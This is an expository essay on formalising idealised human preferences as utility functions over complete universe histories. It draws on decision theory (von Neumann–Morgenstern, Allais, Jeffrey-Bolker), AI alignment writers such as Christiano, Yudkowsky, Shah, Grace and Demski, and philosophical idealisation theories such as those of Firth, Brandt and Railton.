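# Formalising idealised human preferences as utility functions over universe histories

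## Utility functions, universe histories and idealised preferences

Idealised preferences are the preferences a person would have after certain improvements, such as knowing more or deliberating for longer. Moral philosophers and economists use them to define what is good for someone, because what people want at a given moment often reflects ignorance and haste. Researchers in artificial intelligence also use them to define what a very powerful machine should aim at. Several of their proposals represent idealised preferences as a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, where each outcome is a complete possible history of the universe.

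The mathematics comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs, preferences and choices should fit together. Its central theorem applies to both wise and foolish preferences.

### Outcomes and lotteries

An outcome is something a person cares about for its own sake, rather than as a means to something else. How much an outcome has to include depends on the decision. "Dry but encumbered" is enough detail for deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but not for deciding how the whole future should go. For that, Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) distinguishes two much larger kinds of outcome. A world state is a snapshot of the universe at one instant, while a world-trajectory, or universe history, is everything that happens from beginning to end. Most of the proposals use histories, because some things people care about, such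 as playing a song all the way through, happen over time and can't be identified from a single instant.

Nobody gets to pick a history. People pick actions, and each action makes some histories likelier than others. Decision theorists model this with lotteries. A lottery assigns a probability to each outcome, and the probabilities sum to one; getting a particular history for certain is just the lottery that gives it probability one. If a lottery L gives the histories h₁, h₂, … the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, then its expected utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by probability:

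EU(L) = p₁U(h₁) + p₂U(h₂) + …

This average can guide choice only if the utilities represent more than an order of preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. She assigns utility 10 to being dry and unencumbered, 5 to being dry with an umbrella, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the order is the same, but taking the umbrella yields 4 and leaving it yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it at home. The decision depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities, so a theory that uses them needs to explain what they measure.

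Economists once equated utility with pleasure and explained people's preferences as a desire for more of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* describes how the philosopher Frank Ramsey, in the 1920s, and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in 1944, reversed this order by deriving a utility function from a person's preferences among lotteries. On their approach, utility measures how strongly a person prefers an outcome relative to others. The outcome need not be pleasant or even concern her, so a utility function can also represent the preferences of a parent who would die to save a child.

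### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between lotteries obey four axioms ranks those lotteries as if she were maximising the expectation of some utility function. Decision theorists call this kind of result a representation theorem.

1. **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. Indifference is a definite verdict, that the two are equally good. Having no verdict breaks the axiom.
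2. **Transitivity.** If she likes the first of three lotteries at least as much as the second, and the second at least as much as the third, then she likes the first at least as much as the third.
3. **Continuity.** If she prefers A to B and B to C, then some probability p makes her indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with chance p of A and chance 1 − p of C. No outcome is so bad that she would refuse every gamble, however safe, that might end in it.
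4. **Independence.** Take two lotteries and mix each of them with the same chance (short of certainty) of the same third lottery. Her preference between the two mixtures must match her preference between the original two. What the options have in common makes no difference.

Continuity tends to look wrong at first. Many people would say they wouldn't accept any chance of death, however small, for ten dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) answers that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill they had dropped, even though crossing carries a small chance of death.

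The theorem says that a person's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function U, from outcomes to real numbers, such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The encyclopedia states this result for a finite set of outcomes. There may well be infinitely many universe histories, but the result also holds for an infinite set if each lottery has only finitely many possible outcomes.

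Suppose that Ada ranks three histories, A first, then B, then C. That gives an order and no gaps. To find the gaps, offer her B for certain against a lottery between A and C, and vary the odds until she has no preference either way. Say this happens when the lottery gives A a 60% chance and C a 40% chance. Set U(A) = 1 and U(C) = 0. Since Ada is indifferent, B must have the same expected utility as the lottery, so

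U(B) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

B lies 60% of the way up from C to A. If she had demanded a 95% chance of A before giving up B, B would have scored 0.95, meaning she valued it nearly as much as A.

The 1 and the 0 were arbitrary. Setting U(A) = 30 and U(C) = 20 gives U(B) = 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26, and all of Ada's preferences among lotteries stay the same. Her preferences determine U only up to a positive linear transformation, which means we can multiply it by a positive constant and add any constant, much as we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. So neither "B is 0.6 times as good as A" nor "C is worth nothing to Ada" is meaningful. Utilities can't be compared between people either. If Ada's brother shares her ranking and her 60% threshold, the same function represents them both, even though the three histories might range from terrible to wonderful for Ada and only from bad to slightly less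 bad for him.

### From a person to a function

Nothing so far involves idealisation. The proposals bring it in at the front, by changing whose preferences the theorem gets to work on. Their common template has the form

person → idealisation procedure → preferences → U.

An idealisation procedure is a real or hypothetical process that improves a person in specified ways. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), the specification usually includes rational reflection, full information, no pressure and enough time to ponder. If the resulting preferences range over lotteries between universe histories and obey the four axioms, the theorem gives a function U from histories to real numbers. U then serves as the definition of what is good for that person, or as the goal for a machine.

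In AI, this approach is called indirect normativity. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying a machine's values indirectly, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Its best-known instance is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together.

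AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives one of the shortest versions of the template in *Indirect decision theory*, an essay on the website Arbital. He writes that a utility function over possible worlds can "probably" describe his preferences, but that it is unlikely to have a simple specification, and that if it has one, he doesn't know it. He therefore defines U(w), for any world w (here, a complete universe history), as how good he would judge w to be after idealised reflection. This specifies a function without giving a way to compute it, just as "the weight of the oldest tree in the forest" specifies a number that nobody has measured. The hope is that a capable AI could still use the function by estimating what he would conclude and allowing for its own uncertainty.

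The definition converts a judgement of goodness directly into a number, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern derive the number from preferences among lotteries. This hides a requirement, because a judgement such as "rather good" is not a real number. For the expected value of U to be meaningful, the reflective Christiano must be able not only to rank worlds but also to say, as Ada did, what risk of C he would accept for a chance at A, and his answers must satisfy the axioms.

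To choose an action a by its expected utility, a machine also needs a probability for each world on the supposition that it does a, and decision theorists disagree about what such a supposition means. Christiano would like to leave that to the idealised reflection too, so he defines a second function over actions: U′(a) is how good he would judge a to be after the same process. He suspects that U′ may be easier to define. Possible worlds are vast, and evaluating them might take people so long that they became very different people, whereas "actions are close to home". The idealised judge must now be able to work out what each action leads to, but Christiano replies that the judge need only be as wise as the AI being guided, since consequences that the AI cannot foresee could not have changed the AI's choice. This reply seems right within its limits, and U′ is a useful reminder that idealised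 judgement doesn't have to attach to whole histories.

### Whether each person has such a function

Christiano's "probably" applies to the substantial hypothesis that, for any given person, there is some utility function to which her values would converge if she had the right time and resources for reflection. The hypothesis concerns each person separately, so it could be true of both Ada and her brother even if they settled on different functions and no further thought would bring them to agree. The claim that everyone would arrive at roughly the same function is separate and much bolder, and it matters mainly to people who want a single goal for all humanity.

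The hypothesis also leaves open how people behave now. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory*, the descriptive version of expected utility theory holds that observers can describe agents as if they attached utilities and probabilities to the consequences of their acts. The standard evidence against this version comes from a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. In the variant in the encyclopedia's *Decision Theory*, the first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the certain money. The second choice is between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, with nothing otherwise. Many of the same people choose the 33% chance of $2,500.

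No utility function u over sums of money fits both answers. Preferring the certain money means that u(2400) is greater than 0.33u(2500) + 0.66u(2400) + 0.01u(0). Subtracting 0.66u(2400) from both sides gives 0.34u(2400) greater than 0.33u(2500) + 0.01u(0). The second preference gives the reverse inequality after subtracting 0.66u(0) from both sides. Together, the two preferences violate Independence, because the two pairs of options differ only in what 66 of the 100 tickets pay, and within each pair both options pay the same on those tickets.

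This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis about reflection. Someone who sees the algebra may decide that one of her answers was a mistake, and idealisation is partly meant to correct mistakes. But she may also stand by both. Accepting a 1% risk of nothing in place of a sure 2,400 dollars feels different from adding one percentage point to a risk she already runs, and many people find nothing irrational in this pattern of choices. If her preferences still follow the pattern after full reflection, and money is all she cares about in the prizes, then no U represents them.

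Gaps in a person's preferences raise a more basic difficulty. The encyclopedia's *Preferences* sorts them by whether and how they could close. Sometimes the person already has a complete ranking, and introspection or better information uncovers it. In other cases the gap could close in several ways and nothing yet determines which, so the utility function that reflection produces might depend on when the person reflects. Some gaps may never close. The entry's example is a person who cannot say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. If she still cannot say after ideal reflection, no utility function represents her idealised preferences.

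Now suppose the procedure goes well for Ada. Before reflection, she was indifferent between B and a 60% chance of A. During the procedure she learns what A would really be like and loses some prejudices, and afterwards she is indifferent between B and an 80% chance of A. Her idealised utility function gives B a utility of 0.8, where the old one gave it 0.6. Both sets of preferences obey the axioms, which, as Ngo stresses, constrain what a person prefers at a single point in time. The theorem therefore gives no reason to trust 0.8 over 0.6. The new figure is the better guide to Ada's good because of what happened during the procedure, which has its own standards. *Recognising the importance of preference change* argues that standards such as full information and freedom from pressure are themselves meta-preferences, meaning preferences about which of a person's preferences should win out.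 These standards helped determine the figure of 0.8, but they can't be recovered from it.

A similar gap exists for ordinary, unidealised utility functions. Several philosophers, including Hampton and Zynda, have pointed out that being representable by a utility function is not the same as having one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even an exact representation need not show what the preferences are based on. This hardly matters for most purposes in economics, but it matters more when the function is supposed to define a person's good, or to direct a machine that will act on it without consulting her again. In those cases, it is important whether U captures the idealisation or only records its result.

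## Why the function ranges over whole histories, and what that costs

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem works with any set of outcomes, so the domain of U (the set of things to which U assigns numbers) need not be complete universe histories. Smaller domains are easier to think about, but they leave out things people care about.

### Experiences, world states and histories

The narrowest candidate domain for U contains only the person's own experiences. U might then be her lifetime pleasure minus her lifetime pain, and her friends' survival would count only through its effect on how she feels. There is a tempting argument that every utility function must be like this. The outside world can influence your decisions only through your state of mind, so you can only choose between outcomes by comparing the experiences you expect to have. If you say you would die to save other people, a defender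 replies that you must expect enormous satisfaction in the moments before death.

Peter de Blanc, in *The Domain of Your Utility Function* (2009), answers that the argument confuses your present mind, which evaluates a plan, with your later mind, which is part of the future being evaluated. You evaluate a plan by imagining the futures it might lead to. The imagining happens in your present mind, but the imagined futures contain other people and animals as well as your own later mind. You can score a future on any of these features, and your preferences among lotteries will still obey the axioms. De Blanc also doubts the argument's psychology, since a few moments of satisfaction could hardly outweigh the rest of a life.

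A commenter on de Blanc's essay offers a good test of whether people care only about their experiences. Your best friend is dying, and you can have one of two pills. Pill A cures him but leaves you convinced for the rest of your life that he died. Pill B lets him die but leaves you convinced that he recovered and moved to another planet, and you occasionally hallucinate pleasant conversations with him. Pill B gives you the better experiences, so a machine that optimised only your experiences would give you that one, but most people would presumably choose pill A. Someone who thinks only experiences matter can reply that choosing B would feel dreadful. It would, but only for a minute, and the happy conversations would continue for decades, so this reply again requires a brief feeling to outweigh most of a lifetime. Another commenter objects that sense data are all an agent ever has to go on.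 They are your only evidence about your friend's health, but you are still using them to estimate his health.

World states do better, because a snapshot of the universe includes the friend. A function over states can also take into account the states before the last one. In the version that *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* examines, each state has a fixed value, and the agent tries to maximise the total over all the states it passes through. This works for anything that adds up moment by moment, such as years of good health.

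It doesn't work for Ngo's example of an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. Let r₁ be 1 if someone reads it in the first year and 0 if nobody does, and so on up to r₁₀₀₀. Adding these up gives a score of 999 to a future with a single missed year, which is nearly perfect. But the author wanted an unbroken chain, and the quantity that matters to her is the product

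r₁ × r₂ × … × r₁₀₀₀,

which is 1 if the chain holds and 0 if it breaks anywhere. A reader in the thousandth year completes her achievement if the chain has held, and is worth nothing to this goal if it broke in year 412. Yet the world in the thousandth year could look the same either way, since records get lost and people falsify them. No snapshot contains enough information to settle whether she succeeded.

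Ngo credits Rohin Shah, who also works on AI alignment, with the example of wanting to play a song all the way through. Suppose the musician plays only the final note but falsely believes he has played everything before it. His memories and the sound in the room could be the same as at the end of a real performance, but he still wouldn't have done what he wanted.

A physicist might object that the fundamental laws are reversible, so a sufficiently exact description of the universe now would reveal everything that ever happened in it. Ngo replies that theories of advanced AI shouldn't depend on such low-level features of physics. He adds that if the objection succeeded, a function over states would have every problem of a function over histories. The second reply seems stronger, because a state would then contain the same information as a history.

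Much of ordinary morality also depends on the past. For example, whether you are keeping a promise depends on what you said last year. Ngo thinks that people who judge actions by duty or by character, as almost everyone does to some extent, care about histories rather than states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that philosophers who want to fit such views into decision theory include the action in the description of its outcome, so that getting money by lying and getting it honestly count as different outcomes. Complete histories already include these differences. They also contain every state and every experience, so any utility function over states or experiences has a counterpart over histories. But functions over histories can also represent preferences that nobody would want to include.

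### Any behaviour maximises some function

Shah argued against the idea that the mathematics of expected utility shows how very capable machines will behave, using a short construction that others had noticed before him. The construction starts with any agent's policy, the rule that fixes what it does after every possible course of events, and then defines a utility function over complete histories.

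U(h) = 1 if every action that the agent takes in history h follows the policy, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy is certain to bring about a history with utility 1, whatever the rest of the world does. Its expected utility is therefore 1, and no lottery can do better, because U never exceeds 1. So the agent maximises expected utility, and nothing in the proof depended on what the policy was. (It does matter that a single departure costs everything. If U awarded a point for each action that followed the policy, an agent that could live longer by departing once might collect more points that way.)

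Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) illustrates the construction with a creature that just twitches on the ground. The creature might want to make the right twitch at each moment, given everything that has happened so far. It might want the whole universe to unfold exactly as it does, twitches included. Or it might be indifferent between all histories, in which case anything it does is optimal. Someone who only watches the creature can't rule out any of these.

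Because of the same freedom, behaviour that looks plainly irrational can count as coherent. Ngo describes a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, another $50 to go on to Berkeley, and a third $50 to return to San Francisco. If the outcomes are cities, she has preferred San Jose to San Francisco, Berkeley to San Jose and San Francisco to Berkeley. These preferences are circular, which violates Transitivity, and she has spent $150 to end up where she started. Yudkowsky uses a trip of this kind as an example of incoherence. But if the outcomes are complete histories, she may prefer histories in which she makes the round trip to the others available. Grace points out that people often pay to fly to Paris and pay again to fly home, and nobody thinks the airline has exploited them.

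Defining the utility function over world states instead would not make the traveller's preferences circular either, because she never returns to exactly the same state. Ngo observes that she is now slightly older, has new memories and may be sunburned. Her preferences are circular only under a coarser description that treats San Francisco in the morning and San Francisco in the evening as the same outcome.

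Philosophers have the same worry about redescribing outcomes. The Allais choices, which no utility function over sums of money can fit, become consistent if we split one outcome in two. John Broome suggested that if winning nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 is worse than winning nothing in a gamble that would probably have failed anyway, the two should count as different outcomes. We can give an ordinary loss utility 0, a loss with regret −1, $2,400 utility 1 and $2,500 utility 1.04. In the first choice, the sure $2,400 then has utility 1, while the lottery has expected utility 0.33 × 1.04 + 0.66 × 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.9932. In the second, the 33% chance of $2,500 has expected utility 0.3432 and the 34% chance of $2,400 has 0.34. The function now agrees with both popular answers. This may well be the right description of people who feel regret. But a similar redescription can rescue any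 apparent violation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the criticism that expected utility theory then becomes "effectively vacuous" as a standard of rationality.

For idealised preferences, the consequence is worse than a loss of predictive power. Even if we assign a number to every history at random, ranking lotteries by their expected number satisfies all four axioms. Ada's reflection could therefore go wrong without violating them. Years of solitary thought might unhinge her and leave her caring only that as many people as possible walk clockwise around lampposts. If her preferences satisfy the axioms, she has a utility function over histories, just as a wise Ada would, and we can't use the axioms to decide which of them to trust.

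### What still constrains the function

The axioms still exclude some preferences. Shah's construction concerns behaviour, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns preferences among all possible lotteries, most of which nobody will ever face. Suppose that, among three complete histories, Ada prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. We can't make these preferences consistent by supposing that B involves a sunburn in one comparison and not in the other, because a complete history already specifies every sunburn. Her preferences violate Transitivity, so no function over histories represents them.

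Ada's choices could never reveal this inconsistency, though. A history in which someone offers her A or B is different from one in which someone offers her B or C, so the same B can't be on offer both times. We would have to ask for her judgements instead of watching what she does. Proposals like Christiano's do rely on judgements, since they define U by what a person would judge after reflection. Under these proposals, U exists only if Ada's judgements fit together, which they might not. But the Ada who cares about lampposts can meet that condition.

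A different repair makes the outcomes coarser. People normally ignore differences that don't matter to them, such as Ngo's example of the exact pattern of static on a television. We could group histories that differ only in ways nobody cares about, and require U to give every history in a group the same number. This rules out the utility function that suited the twitching creature, because any group containing its exact sequence of twitches also contains histories with slightly different twitches. If the groups record only where the traveller is and how much money she has, her round trip is a pure loss again.

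It is hard to say how the groups should be drawn up. A list of features that leaves out the pleasure of travelling would make every tourist look irrational, but no axiom forbids an agent from caring intensely about television static. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two kinds of extra constraint that could help. An empirical constraint selects the description that best balances simplicity against fit with the person's other attitudes. A normative constraint limits the differences that a person may reasonably care about. Some theorists instead accept that everyone's preferences can be made to fit the theory, and use it to organise a description of someone's beliefs and desires.

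Idealisation makes the list even harder to draw up. If Ada writes it before she reflects, she will leave out whatever she would have learned to care about. If she writes it afterwards and is by then deranged, she will include lampposts. A normative limit could rule out the lampposts, but setting one requires a view about what is worth wanting, which the idealisation procedure was supposed to help us find out.

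Grace accepts that any behaviour is consistent with maximising some utility function, but denies that this makes coherence irrelevant. Conflicting preferences can produce behaviour that looks coherent. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither partner will let the car move until the other gives way. Both cars are standing still, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument.

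Her example of an artificial agent is an assistant that signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week, accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't attend the classes. We could explain these choices by saying that the assistant likes accepting offers. But if it actually wants its user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs these inconsistently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change, and so do its builders. Competition with more consistent agents may add to the pressure.

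Grace expects a creature under this pressure to end up wanting roughly what it wanted before, while wasting less effort working against itself. For example, a creature that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a desire to ride a dolphin. She therefore thinks that reform tends to make agents more goal-directed, meaning roughly that they steer towards similar outcomes in many situations and gather resources on the way. She offers this as a guess about probabilities and doesn't know how strong the pressure is. It evidently hasn't made humans coherent, since people still give the Allais answers after hundreds of thousands of years. She also isn't sure that an incoherent creature should want to reform by its own standards.

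If Grace is right, reflection that only removes conflicts should leave Ada recognisably herself, and the lampposts become less likely. But such reflection also leaves odd preferences unchanged if they are consistent. Grace's own example is a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on every other day. The same applies to someone who consistently cares less about the suffering of foreigners. If idealisation is meant to correct that prejudice, it must require more than coherence.

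### A preference that no program can compute

Abram Demski, in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), objects to histories on other grounds. He argues against a view he calls reductive utility, which holds that the possible worlds are complete physical configurations of the universe, that a rational agent's preferences take the form of a function from these worlds to real numbers, and that this function is computable. Computable means that some program, given any margin of error and an endless string of ones and zeros describing a world, stops after finitely many steps and prints a number within that margin of the world's true utility.

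Requiring U to be computable excludes some simple preferences, though the requirement is attractive because an agent can't easily use a function it can't calculate. For example, you might have a button that you can press on any day, and care only that you press it eventually. U is then 1 if you ever press it and 0 if you never do. We can write a history as a string of digits, one for each day, with a 1 on days when you press the button and a 0 on other days.

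Suppose some program computes U to any precision we request, and we request an answer within ¼ of the true value. For the history 0000…, in which you never press the button, the true utility is 0, so the program must eventually stop and print a number no greater than ¼. By then it has read only finitely many digits, all from the first N days for some N. Now consider a history with zeros for the first N days and a 1 on the next day. The program reads the same digits, so it prints the same number. But you press the button in this history, so its utility is 1, and the program should have printed at least ¾. The same argument applies to every program, so U is not computable.

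U is not computable because the next digit can move it from 0 to 1 however many empty days have passed, while a computable function must become less and less sensitive to the distant future. "Press the button within a hundred days" causes no difficulty, because the program can check all hundred. A function that gives ½ for pressing on the first day, ¼ for the second, ⅛ for the third and so on is also computable, since after enough empty days the remaining possibilities hardly affect its value. So is the utility function for the thousand-year book, if a program can recognise a reader. The problem would disappear if the universe were certain to end by a known date.

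A reviewer commenting on Demski's post doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions at all, and would rather understand the simpler computable ones thoroughly first. That is a reasonable research strategy, but preferences of this form are ordinary. Someone who wants humanity never to die out, or slavery never to return, cares about an endless future in the same all-or-nothing way. The proof also applies to idealised judges. If Christiano's reflective self must judge a history after inspecting finitely many of its days, he can't reliably distinguish a future in which humanity lasts for ever from one in which it dies out after the last day he inspects. He could if someone told him "in this future, humanity never dies out", but then he would be evaluating a statement about the history instead of the history itself.

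### Valuing propositions

Evaluating statements is also much closer to what people do. People think in short descriptions, and nobody could read a complete history, which would have to specify every physical detail of the universe at every moment. A complete history may also contain things the person has never thought of. Decision theorists call this unawareness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a challenge to all existing normative theories of choice.

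Lotteries between complete histories are even stranger. To measure Ada's utilities, we asked her to compare B with a gamble between A and C. If A and C are complete, they specify every event that occurs, and those events may not include the drawing of this lottery. If they don't, no real draw could produce A or C. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* quotes the mathematician Ethan Bolker's objection that it is unreasonable to ask people for preferences about events or lotteries they feel cannot occur.

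Bolker's own work supplied part of an alternative. In 1965, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory in which people believe and desire the same kind of thing, namely propositions, such as "it rains tomorrow" or "I take the job". Bolker then proved its representation theorem. Each proposition p gets a probability and a desirability. If p₁, p₂, … are the different ways in which p could be true, with no overlaps and nothing left out, then

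Des(p) = Des(p₁) × P(p₁ | p) + Des(p₂) × P(p₂ | p) + …

where P(p₁ | p) is the probability of p₁ given that p is true. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* uses the example of someone who prefers the Museum of Jurassic Technology to the Getty Museum. Say their desirabilities are 10 and 4, and that if she visits exactly one of them, there is a 25% chance that it is the first. The desirability of visiting one or the other is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.5. It has to lie between 4 and 10, and this requirement, called Averaging, is the distinctive axiom of the theory.

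The formula looks like expected utility, but it has no most detailed level of description. "She visits the Getty" divides into visits on crowded days and visits on quiet days, and each divides further. Bolker's theorem assumes that the division never stops, because any proposition can be split by how some extra coin would land. So no proposition is a complete history. A person can assign desirabilities to the propositions she understands, as long as the desirabilities stay consistent when she divides the propositions. Actions are also propositions, so Christiano's U′, which scored actions directly, was already a step in this direction.

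Demski shows how this helps with the button. An agent needs only a probability that it will eventually press the button, which it can revise every day without inspecting an endless history. Suppose it initially assigns probability ½ to never pressing, ¼ to first pressing on day one, ⅛ to day two and so on. The desirability of its situation is then ½. After one day without a press this falls to ⅓, after two days to ⅕, and after n days to 1/(2ⁿ + 1). Each figure is easy to calculate, although no program can compute the underlying function over histories. Pressing the button is worth 1, so the agent presses it straight away.

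The reviewer found a case in which this fails. A randomly chosen computer program is run, and the button goes down on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. Anyone can check whether the button has gone down by a given day, but the probability that it ever goes down is the probability that a random program eventually halts, which no program can compute. Moving from histories to propositions therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent can calculate what it needs. The reviewer also complains that Demski never explains what language the propositions should be in. Demski later wrote that he had included computability in the view he was criticising partly for illustration, and that the case for defining utility on propositions is separate. That case seems to survive the reviewer's example, because it rests mainly on what people are able to evaluate.

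Jeffrey's theory has a drawback too, because a person's preferences among propositions don't always fix her probabilities or the relative sizes of the gaps between her desirabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same preferences can fit two probability functions that differ even on which of two propositions is more likely. The philosopher James Joyce doesn't regard this as a defect, since he sees no reason why preferences alone should reveal everything a person believes. If we also ask her which propositions she finds more probable, and her answers meet certain conditions, her probabilities and desirabilities become as definite as in the older theory. An idealisation procedure could include these questions.

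A more important difference is that desirabilities depend on beliefs. Suppose Ada wants to move to the coast because she expects to sail there, and then learns that the harbour has closed. "I move to the coast" becomes less desirable to her, although she likes sailing as much as ever. The news would not change her ranking of complete histories if she fully understood them, because each history already specifies whether the harbour is open. People can't produce such a ranking, so an idealisation procedure has to start from preferences that mix what they want with what they expect.

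## What idealisation is supposed to change

The easiest way to improve someone's preferences is to correct their expectations. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a case where nothing else has to change. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would fulfil his request without helping him, since he only wanted the box with the diamond.

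Suppose that getting the diamond has a utility of 1, getting an empty box has a utility of 0, and Fred is 80% sure that the diamond is in box A. Box A then has an expected utility of 0.8 and box B 0.2. Once he learns that the diamond is in box B, box A has an expected utility of 0 and box B 1. His preference between the boxes has reversed, but only the probabilities have changed. This is corrective idealisation, which removes mistakes about how to get what the person already wants.

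Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what code Fred would want for an AI meant to benefit humanity. Fred would need years of education to answer. In the process he would reject many of his present beliefs and face moral questions he can't yet put into words, and slightly different events would probably lead him to write different AIs. Fred already has some relevant wishes. For example, he wouldn't want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip is. But these wishes don't determine what code he would want. Answering that question takes substantive idealisation, which settles what a person ultimately wants by resolving conflicts, dropping some values and forming others.

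### Five improvements

Idealisers usually start by giving the person true beliefs, as in Fred's case, and then full information, meaning every fact that could bear on her preferences. Many also want the information to be vivid. Someone can know how many children a disease kills each year and feel nothing, but her idealised self is supposed to grasp what the number stands for. A vivid picture of facts she already knew may show her that she had misjudged what something is like, or it may just make her care more.

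More time and intelligence can help a person find better ways to reach her goals, but they may also change the goals themselves. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, you plan to get a banana with an elaborate arrangement of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought you would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. You still want the banana as much as before. A person who thinks for fifty years, however, will also think about her goals, and an instruction to think for longer doesn't rule out changing them.

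Idealisation is also supposed to make a person's values consistent. If her convictions contradict one another, she has to give something up, and there is usually more than one way to do so. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, see an advantage in extrapolating people's values because the process may resolve such contradictions and make the values simpler. They wonder whether a person would still demand regular ice cream if she could choose her preferences instead of taking them from evolution and culture. She might not, but then her values would be simpler because what she wants had changed.

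The last improvement, becoming more the person one wishes to be, works through meta-preferences. Muehlhauser and Helm describe Mary, who wants to eat cake but wishes she didn't, and Anthony, a sociopath who reads about altruism and wishes he wanted to help others as most people do. Fulfilling Mary's wish would remove a desire and fulfilling Anthony's would add one, and neither change requires correcting a false belief.

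### Observers and advisers

Philosophers have combined these improvements in different ways. They disagree about whose improved attitudes count, and about what those attitudes should be directed at.

In 1952, Roderick Firth published what the philosopher Jason Kawall calls perhaps the best-known explicit defence of an ideal observer theory. Firth's observer knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them all vividly, has no personal stake in what happens, feels no passion for or against particular people, and is consistent. An act is right if this observer would approve of it. Firth excludes moral facts from the observer's knowledge because including them would make the definition circular. The observer has none of Ada's projects or attachments, because it is not an improved version of her or of anyone else in particular. It therefore gives the same moral verdict on an act for her and for her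 brother, and it doesn't show what would be good for her.

Richard Brandt took a similar approach in his early work, but his book *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) starts from the person's own desires. In what he calls cognitive psychotherapy, the person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Brandt calls the desires that survive this process rational. Suppose Ada avoids dogs because one bit her when she was four. Reminding herself again and again how gentle her neighbour's dog is might wear the aversion away. If it doesn't, the aversion is rational by Brandt's standard. He deliberately sets no test for the content of a desire, so the result depends entirely on how her psychology responds to facts.

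A fully informed person may also want things that would be useless to her present self. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) imagines a person A and an improved version, A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of A and his surroundings and makes no mistakes in working out how to achieve his ends. A+ doesn't want any more information because he already has it all, but A may badly need some. Railton therefore treats A+ as an adviser and asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's situation.

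Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't realise it. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, while clear liquids would soon help. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed counterpart, knows this and knows how unappealing Lonnie would find clear liquids, but would still want Lonnie to want them. Tad, another traveller in the same condition, wants clear liquids, drinks them and perks up. Railton explains the difference by saying that Tad's wants were closer to his interests.

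Railton holds that facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances make clear liquids good for him, and that these facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus would recommend them. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines a view that reverses this order of explanation, which he calls idealizing subjectivism: something is valuable relative to a person because an idealised version of her would value it. The order hardly matters for dehydration, since clear liquids are good for Lonnie on both views. It matters more when Ada wonders whether to devote her life to music or to medicine. On Railton's view there is already a fact for her adviser to get right, whereas on the subjectivist view the adviser's verdict creates the fact. Railton admits that his adviser might be unreliable, since giving someone more information may change the desires we want to learn about.

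Michael Smith asked for more in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, which he restates and partly retracts in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024). The person must not be ignorant or mistaken about means, and her desires must respond to vivid imagining, be suitably general and form a coherent, unified set. Smith distinguishes an exemplar, whose behaviour we copy, from an adviser, and like Railton he prefers the adviser. Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, rejects the demand for unity, arguing that rational deliberation doesn't require us to make our desires systematically justifiable. This seems plausible for many ordinary attachments. A woman who supports one football club and ignores the others may have no principle that justifies the difference, and it isn't obvious that she needs one.

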